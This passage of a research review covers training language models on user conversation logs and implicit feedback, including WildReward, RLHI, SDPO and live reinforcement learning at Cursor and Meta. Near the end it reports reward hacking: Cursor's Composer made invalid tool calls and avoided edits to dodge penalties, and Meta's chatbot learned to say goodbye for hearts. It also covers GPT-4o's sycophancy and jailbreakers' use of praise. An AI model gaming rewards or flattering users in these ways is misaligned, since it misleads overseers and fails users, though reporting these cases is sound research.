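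Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WildLong*, came closer to testing this for assistants. They took 32,000 long WildChat exchanges and had GPT-4 list features of each request, such as the task, the user's intention and the tone. They then combined up to six features at a time by moving at random from one to another. The chance of each move was proportional to how often the two features appeared together in the log. If an analysis task appeared with a formal tone 30 times and a humorous one 10 times, a move from that task to the formal tone was three times as likely as a move to the humorous one. GPT-4 turned each combination into a request, adapted it to a long web document and wrote the response.

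With 20,000 examples of each kind, they compared this method with two simpler ones on RULER, a test of handling long texts:

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat's long conversations, unchanged | 73.0 | 82.2 |
| WildChat's instructions with web documents | 74.2 | 82.2 |
| recombined features with web documents | 78.0 | 82.6 |

Moving real instructions to web documents raised Mistral's RULER score by about a point and did not improve Llama's. Recombining the features helped Mistral more, so keeping each user's request intact had no advantage on this benchmark. But RULER uses artificial tasks, such as finding a fact hidden in a long text, so it is a poor measure of whether a model understands what people want.

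### Inventing a user for each document

*From Real to Synthetic* simulates the user. Its method, attributed grounding, starts with 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets. All seven are labelled as human, although one, UltraChat, is synthetic. Cleaning and removing near-duplicates left 690,000 opening requests. A model scored these on seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and creativity, and the 29,000 that met all seven became the seed set, RealQuestions.

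Llama-3-70B extracted the key concepts from each seed request, and a Google search found a related web page. The model then generated a description of who might have read that page and why they then made the request. These examples guided the second stage, in which Llama-3-8B was given a new web page and generated a user, a motive, and that user's request. After filtering, this produced the million instructions in SynthQuestions.

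Unlike in FineInstructions, the page here inspires the request, which must be answerable without it. The response therefore needs to include much less of the page's information.

Llama-3-8B scored 15.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on 100,000 of these grounded instructions, compared with about 10.7 when a model wrote new requests from the seed examples alone. But the baseline removes the document, the user and the motive together, so the comparison can't show whether imagining a user adds anything beyond having the document.

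The simulated users also make much more demanding requests than real ones. Before filtering, 45% of the generated requests met all seven criteria, compared with about 4% of the cleaned human requests. This is partly by design, because the prompt for generating requests lists the same criteria and includes an instruction to write something "challenging for the most capable AI".

In one example, the page is an advertisement for a home-care company in Connecticut. The model writes a prompt in which a family caregiver asks for a customised cleaning package, a cost-benefit analysis and an explanation of why the package is the most suitable option. A real caregiver would probably ask what the service costs. The model's prompt is also impossible to answer properly because it omits the company's prices and the contents of the basic package.

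Real requests are often short and unclear. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared three synthetic sets of queries with 1,000 real ones sent to a working document-search assistant. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8% were single words. A set of model-written keyword queries had a median length of 6 words, close to the real queries' 5.5, but only 0.2% were single words. A model trained only on complete, detailed requests has few examples from which to learn how to interpret a one-word request or ask the user what it means. In discussing WildLong, Li and colleagues similarly warn that synthetic requests may lack the ambiguity and cultural detail of human ones.

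Training on a small number of well-chosen real requests can also work well. In *From Real to Synthetic*, Llama-3-8B scored 16.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the 29,000 RealQuestions. It scored 18.9 after training on the million SynthQuestions, which come from simulated users and are 34 times as numerous.

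## Reading approval and complaint in users' next messages

Besides making requests, users in conversation logs react to the chatbot's replies, usually without rating them. They may thank the chatbot, point out a mistake, or ask the same question again in different words. These reactions are implicit feedback, as opposed to explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up.

To use a reaction in preference learning, a developer normally turns it into a label on the preceding reply. Suppose someone asks what to pack for a week in Norway, the chatbot lists summer clothes, and the user types "No, I'm going in January." A person or a model reads all three messages and classifies the last one as a complaint. The training record consists of the question, the list of summer clothes and the label "bad", which is the kind of data KTO uses. It leaves out the complaint, including the useful information that the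 trip is in January. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels and train on the follow-up messages directly.

### Five types of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts reactions into five types. The table below illustrates them using the packing list, and the last column shows how many cases the researchers found in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

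| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "What should I pack for Norway in winter?" | 37 |
| Point out an error, with a correction | "No, I'm going in January." | 18 |
| Point out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure I won't need boots?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The 101 cases come from 77 of 223 English conversations with more than one exchange. Criticism outnumbers praise by ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has little practical use. Jin and colleagues add that satisfied users often just leave. A log therefore has few clear labels for good replies, and when a conversation stops, the user may have been satisfied or given up.

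Requests for clarification are hard to separate from new questions. One user asked how the chatbot worked, got a short explanation, and replied, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A model labelled this as a request for clarification, which counts as mild criticism of the explanation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had labelled it as a new question, but they consider many such cases debatable.

Some labelling schemes also use what happens after the user's message. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers developers' prompts to a coding assistant, treats an apology in the assistant's next reply as evidence that the user was unhappy. It uses the label "cannot judge" when a user pastes in a new error message without comment, but counts an error directly caused by the assistant's last suggestion as dissatisfaction.

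### How often users give feedback

Estimates of the share of follow-up messages in WildChat that express approval or complaint range from less than a fifth to nearly all. The lowest comes from *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reward model trained on users' reactions. The paper used gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 follow-ups and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.

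| Count | Labeller | What counts as feedback | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | clear praise or criticism | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | another attempt at a request, with something added | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | the researchers | any of the five types above | 92% |

Jin and colleagues' 26.5% is a share of all user messages, but 27% of those messages are opening requests, which can't be feedback. As a share of follow-ups, it is about 36%. It would be 45% if it also counted praise and unchanged repeats of a request, both of which the five types include.

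Much of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback. One WildChat user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular fictional world, and then how its social classes interpreted it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows something the user wanted from the answer. Under the WildReward team's instructions, a follow-up question with no sign of approval or complaint is neutral. An annotator using the five types could label it a request for clarification if they thought the first reply should have covered social class.

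Jin and colleagues' method probably also raises their count. They gave GPT-4o two of the user's requests but not the chatbot's reply, and their prompt template pairs each later message with the conversation's first request. GPT-4o may therefore classify a message that continues the original task as another attempt at it, even if every reply so far was fine. This could partly explain why 83% of user messages after the fifth turn fall into that category.

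The highest figure, 165 of 179 follow-ups, comes from only 34 WildChat conversations. These conversations average more than five follow-ups each, while the median WildChat conversation has none, and nearly half of the 179 messages come from the fifth turn or later. Length can't fully explain the figure, though, because 30 of the 34 second messages also contained feedback. Liu and colleagues don't seem to apply the five types unusually loosely, since they found 106 feedback messages in almost the same LMSYS conversations where Don-Yehiya and colleagues had found 95. The WildChat sample may just be unusual.

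Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic extractor on the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange and found feedback in 485 of them. The extractor was often wrong, so this count is a rough estimate.

The 18% estimate is the most useful for a developer who needs labels, because it covers messages that contain a fairly clear verdict. The higher figures are closer to a measure of how often people keep working on the same request.

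### How reliable the labels are

Two people reading the same conversation mostly agree on whether it contains feedback and what kind. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Liu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was praise, criticism or neither, and 0.60 for the exact type. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got 0.65 for whether there was any feedback.

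Models do much worse. Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini and compared its labels with their own. Of the messages it marked as feedback, 61% were feedback (precision), and it found 36% of all the feedback (recall). Marking every follow-up as feedback would give a precision of 83% and a recall of 100%, because 271 of the 327 follow-ups in the annotated conversations contain feedback. The reported accuracy is also odd, because it is higher for the three-way task (55%) than for the easier two-way task (42%).

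Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an extractor based on the open model Mixtral. It marked 134 passages in their annotated conversations, and 58 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. When the prompt left out the list of feedback types and asked only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693, and none matched the human annotations. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, since Mixtral gave the top score to over 96% of its answers.

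All these tests measure agreement with an outside reader, who may also misjudge what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages in 107 English conversations, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. The researchers tested whether models could identify these messages, and scored the models on roughly their average precision across all levels of recall.

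| Method | From the user's message | From the reply and the message |
|---|---|---|
| random guessing | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| BERT-small, trained on the task | 33.1 | 33.0 |

The best methods reached only about 33, and BERT-small scored 32.0 when given only the chatbot's reply. The dataset is small, but its examples show why the task is hard. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio, typed only "SHORTER". Another dissatisfied user typed "5 more" after receiving ten unusual uses for a brick, which most readers would take as interest. In a smaller Japanese dataset, a user told the chatbot "No" and explained which television broadcast they meant, but had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

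Satisfaction also depends on the person. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used ratings from 1 to 5 that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies in their own conversations. The scores of general-purpose LLM judges correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.13 to 0.21). A judge that also had a summary of the user's earlier conversations and ratings reached 0.36. This suggests that no single scale of quality will predict what each user thinks, though the study did not test reading reactions, because the judges did not see the user's next message.

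A label can therefore describe the user's reaction correctly and still be a poor training signal. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been a good answer to the original question. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to decide whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same thing. The model classified 47.9% of complaints this way, and a human reviewer judged 86% of a sample of its decisions correct. The rest are better suited to personalization than to general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still argue that feedback is a strong signal, because models that see a complaint fix the fault more often than models that don't.

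### What users praise

Praise is scarce, but Liu and colleagues found a reason not to use all of it. They sampled WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, taking from each log 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random, and scored the requests with a toxicity classifier. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers also read through examples and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for complying with improper requests.

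In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users who praised the model were jailbreaking (trying to talk it out of its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it to go further. Requests that led to praise also had the lowest average quality score, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, the averages were similar, at 0.33 for requests that led to praise and 0.31 for random ones. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels for this analysis, so small differences may not mean much.

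Refusals account for little of the criticism. They make up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat, and they are about as common before praise as before criticism. But their rarity can be a problem, because a model trained on such a log has very few examples to learn how to treat them from.

### A reward model trained on reactions

For WildReward, Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b classify users' follow-up messages in English and Chinese conversations from WildChat-4.8M into five levels of satisfaction.

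| Level | Example from the prompt | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | none |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

They then relabelled neutral messages as positive if they were close in meaning to a positive one within two turns, which added 12,310 examples. They also corrected 572 cases in which users complained after the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 examples.

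By their figures, roughly 55,000 of these examples, or about three in ten, are positive, compared with one in 18 feedback messages in their first count. The broader category of positive engagement explains some of the increase. Another likely reason is that the prompt lets gpt-oss-120b judge the reply itself when the user's message is unclear, labeling it positive if it seems good or rejected if it seems poor. Some of the labels therefore come from an LLM judge, not the user, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many.

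**The loss.** These labels don't come in pairs, so Peng and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinal regression, which respects the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For a conversation and reply $x$ with label $y$, the model estimates three probabilities: that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Writing $p_k$ for $P(y > k \mid x)$, the loss is

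$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[ \mathbb{1}(y > k) \log p_k + \big(1 - \mathbb{1}(y > k)\big) \log(1 - p_k) \Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}(y > k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The score of a reply is

$$R(x) = 1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The score is $1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8$. This is also the expected label, since the same probabilities give label 1 a 10% chance, label 2 20%, label 3 50% and label 4 20%. If the true label is 3, the loss is $-\log(0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8) = 0.69$. It would be 1.53 for label 2 and 3.73 for label 1, so the loss is larger when the prediction is further from the true label.

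These scores are meant to be comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores often are not. On 948 held-out WildChat replies, WildReward was better than several conventional reward models at separating those users had received well from those they had received badly. The test favours WildReward, though, because the test labels came from much the same procedure as its training data.

The table compares the larger WildReward model with INF-ORM, a reward model almost nine times its size, on standard tests. In most of these tests, the model must pick the better of two replies, so guessing scores about 50%.

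| Test | WildReward, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.1 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 54.0 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two of the seven tests, but by a wide margin only on RM-Bench Hard. That test checks whether a model can choose the factually better reply when length and style favor the worse one. The best of the eight conventional models in the comparison scored 62.8 on it. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward does well because real users complain about long answers that are wrong.

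This is plausible, but WildReward also starts from Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind most of its competitors. Without a Qwen3 model trained on ordinary preference pairs for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the lead comes from the users' reactions. Even with those reactions, WildReward is slightly behind at predicting human preferences.

Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and found that those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. This is a more direct sign that the log contributes something.

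A reward model can also score replies that no user reacted to. Peng and colleagues used WildReward to choose preference pairs for DPO from replies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated during training. Llama's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used an older reward model, ArmoRM. When Llama generated all the replies before training began, the average with WildReward was only 58.6.

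**Refusal labels.** Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter WildReward, leaving out each of their two corrections in turn, and tested it on RM-Bench Normal. In this benchmark, the right choice is the refusal for harmful requests and the helpful answer for harmless ones.

| Training data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| both corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| without the 572 refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
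| without the added positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The 572 corrected labels are 0.3% of the data. Without them, the reward model scores an answer above a refusal almost regardless of the request, so an assistant trained on its scores would learn to comply with harmful requests. This is probably because refusals are so rare in WildChat that a few hundred angry reactions account for much of what the model learns about refusals.

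Correcting the labels also makes the model wrongly prefer a refusal for 28% of harmless requests, up from 3%. Peng and colleagues present the correction as an improvement, and the average of the two scores does rise from 63% to 81%, but part of the change is a general preference for refusing. Removing the added positive examples also lowers accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points, even though those examples weren't chosen for safety reasons. The balance between refusing and answering seems easy to upset, and overall accuracy can hide such shifts, since the scores for chat, mathematics and code moved by no more than about 2 points in any of these versions.

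## Training a model on users' corrections

Labels such as those in WildReward show that a user was unhappy, but not what the user wanted changed. Three research groups have used WildChat to train models on the content of users' complaints, but they disagree about how much this helps.

### Rewriting the reply with the complaint in view

The most direct approach is to have a stronger model rewrite the reply after reading the complaint, then train on the new reply. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini. For the user packing for Norway in January, GPT-4o-mini would read the question, the unsuitable list and the complaint, then write a list of winter clothes. The training pair would be the original question and the new list, without the complaint.

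Almost any new reply from GPT-4o-mini would probably be better than the logged one, so Liu and colleagues included two controls. In one, GPT-4o-mini answered the same requests without being given the user's complaint. In the other, it answered requests drawn at random from the log. They trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B with SFT on each set of 20,000 conversations. As another baseline, they used KTO to train on the logged replies, labeled good or bad according to the user's reaction. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench and 500 WildBench tasks.

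| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| logged replies marked good or bad | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| requests that drew complaints, answered afresh | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| the same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

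Vicuna and Mistral got their best MT-Bench scores when trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the user's complaint. But on WildBench, Vicuna scored lower than before this training, and Mistral scored 20 points lower than when it was trained on answers to the same requests written without the complaint. With LMSYS data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint also lowered WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

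Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tests reward different things. WildBench's requests are usually specific and average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench. Training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow such requests less closely. The Norway pair could have this effect, because its question never mentions January and the model learns to answer a general question as if it were about winter.

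They also used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two replies to each request. When the reward model was given only the original request, it scored the reply written with the complaint higher 19% of the time for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat, which is unsurprising because these replies were aimed at a different request. But when the reward model was given the complaint too, the figures rose only to 48% and 44%. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini did no better with the user's complaint than without it.

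### Pairing the original with a rewrite

Jin and colleagues used DPO, so the reply the user complained about stays in the training data as the rejected reply. In the first version of their method, RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the user's follow-up and revises its earlier reply, and the revision becomes the preferred reply. Under the revision prompt, the model must not mention the feedback and must stay within safety guidelines whatever the user suggests.

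The model also reads the user's past messages and writes a persona, a list of up to five points about how this person likes to be answered. The persona then goes into the prompt during training. Writing $x$ for the conversation so far, $p$ for the persona, $y^+$ for the revision and $y^-$ for the original reply, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right)\right]$$

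where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over users and their conversations. (The paper omits the minus sign, which would turn the loss into a quantity to maximize.) This is the DPO loss with the persona added to the prompt. If someone complains that an answer is too long, the model can learn that people who like short answers should get them, rather than that everyone should. A persona can't do much about one-off facts such as a trip in January.

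The second version of RLHI works without user complaints. Llama generates 64 replies to a request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the preference pair. In this version, the user's earlier messages affect training only through the persona.

To test personalization, Jin and colleagues built UserEval from the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model inferred each user's persona from their earlier conversations, then judged whether that user would prefer the new model's reply or ChatGPT's original one. The table compares both versions of RLHI with controls that leave out the user information. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

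| Training | UserEval | UserEval, persona in the prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| replies rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| replies revised using the follow-up | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| reward model without the persona | 47.9 | 48.4 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| reward model with the persona | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

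The main result is that the UserEval score rises from 32.5% to 54.9%. Rewriting from scratch, without the earlier reply or the user's follow-up, reaches 47.3%, so the follow-up accounts for about a third of the gain. On the two standard tests, information about the user adds at most 1.2 points, so users' reactions contribute almost nothing to the jump to 77.9 on AlpacaEval 2. A small effect is expected because those tests have no user history to draw on. Before the length correction, the model trained with the persona-aware reward led by 10 points (83.4 to 73.3), which suggests that it mostly learned to write longer answers.

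UserEval may also overstate the method's benefits, because the judge infers personas with the same prompt that Jin and colleagues used for the training personas. In a small human study, ten people preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The study didn't include the controls, so it can't show what the user's messages contributed.

Users' reactions may also not fit the replies they follow in the training data. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in WildChat with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. In one logged conversation, someone asks for a 2,000-word essay and then complains about ChatGPT's attempt, "i said 2000 + word". In the training data, such a complaint follows an essay by Llama, which might already have been long enough.

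Mismatches like this may be one reason why filtering mattered so much. Jin and colleagues dropped any revision that scored below the original under the persona-aware reward model. They also dropped pairs whose rejected reply was short or poor, and pairs with a large gap in scores, which often come from ambiguous requests. Training on revisions raised the UserEval score by 23.4 points with these filters (the main results imply 22.4) but only 2.5 without them, so the method depends heavily on a conventional reward model to pick which corrections to use.

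The number of users mattered as well. Jin and colleagues trained on conversations from 1,268 people and on an equally large set from 10 heavy users. The more varied set produced higher win rates throughout. WildReward reported a similar result for reward models.

Vague complaints can be useful too, at least in mathematics. WildChat has few suitable conversations, so Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a solution without correcting it, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised Llama's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. But human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the simulated users were much more reliable than real ones.

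### Comparing probabilities before and after the follow-up

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a rewritten reply altogether. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), runs the model over the same logged reply twice, once with the conversation as it stood and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The second prompt presents that message as a future one that should guide the answer. For each token $y_i$ of the reply, they calculate an advantage:

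$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the token given only the conversation $x$ and the earlier part of the reply, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is the probability once the prompt also includes the user's next message, $o$. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. In effect, the model learns to answer as it would have if it had known the user's next message.

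In one of their examples, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
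| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The comma gets nearly all of the penalty because the reply should have stopped there. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is predictable with or without the objection. SFT on this reply would have made every token more probable, and a single "bad" label would have penalized every token, including the correct "YES".

SDPO also doesn't need a classifier to find the complaints. When Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a request for an email with the unrelated question "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero, so the exchange had almost no effect on the model. When the follow-up asked for a more formal email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages.

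The paper offers a theoretical argument that SDPO maximizes the user's hidden reward. It assumes that the model updates on the follow-up as Bayes' rule prescribes, in which case the advantage of a whole reply is

$$\log \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}$$

This is high when the follow-up is more likely after this reply than after others. The assumption makes sense for thanks but not for complaints. A complaint such as "I said YES or NO only" is most likely after a reply that broke the rule, so a model that followed Bayes' rule would make the bad reply more probable. SDPO presumably works because the prompt presents the message as guidance, a role it does not have in the theory.

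For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, which yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. They also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
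|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT, selected | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO, selected | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

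Most of the changes are small enough that chance could explain any one of them, though nearly all the larger ones are improvements. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 is unusually large, but the model did worse on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. The researchers also tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B, so the other models' results may be a fairer guide to what to expect.

Training on the unfiltered random sample had little effect, whereas ordinary SFT on WildFeedback's logged replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2.

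SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers. Real users are less consistent, and some want things they shouldn't get. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish fair corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

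*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the same idea to agents, using the observed result of an action in place of the user's next message. For example, if a command fails, the error message can show which parts of the command to make less probable. The agent has this information only during training.

### Why the results disagree

The three groups used different baselines. Liu and colleagues tested whether using a complaint improves on taking a fresh answer from the same strong model, which is a demanding standard. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared each model only with itself before training. Measuring the users' contribution would have required another run with a generic hint, such as "be more careful", in place of the follow-up. Jin and colleagues made both kinds of comparison, and their method gained 22 points over the untrained model but under 8 points over the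 control.

UserEval rewards matching one person's tastes, while WildBench rewards doing what a detailed request asks for. A model that has learned to anticipate complaints could easily do better on UserEval and worse on WildBench.

Filtering explains some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues trained on whatever GPT-4o-mini labeled a complaint, and those labels are often wrong. When Jin and colleagues skipped their filters, they gained only 2.5 points, close to Liu and colleagues' mixed result. Jin and colleagues also found that DPO beat SFT on the same revisions. SFT makes every word of a rewritten reply more likely, including details that only one user wanted, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that fewer than half of complaints would apply to everyone who made the same request.

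None of these three experiments is a good test of what a company could do with its own traffic, because the users had been reacting to a different model from the one being trained. SDPO in principle requires replies from the current model. Correcting for the fact that the replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead would have required those models' token probabilities, which WildChat doesn't have.

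### Products that train on live interactions

Companies can avoid this mismatch by training on users' reactions to the currently deployed model. Several have described doing this, although they generally turn each reaction into a score rather than training on its wording.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the most detail on the speed of the cycle. Its Tab model suggests edits as a developer types, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on these choices, from over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

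$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After each update, Cursor releases the new version and collects reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

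Cursor later extended this to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which alone may have pleased users. The post gives no margins of error.

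Composer also learned to increase its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward.

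Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product, because real users notice when the work isn't done. But this helps only if the reward reflects what users want. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart. Users give one to about one message in a thousand. The reward model's average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave those versions hearts. The team then added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live traffic.

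| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye. With the higher weight, it sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still typing. Even the 28% increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, a small gain compared with a 16% drop in helpfulness.

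OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI says the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

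Meta's work on chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger is more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. Paid annotators supply the main reward by ranking replies, many of which respond to prompts from live traffic. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. These figures don't measure whether users benefited.

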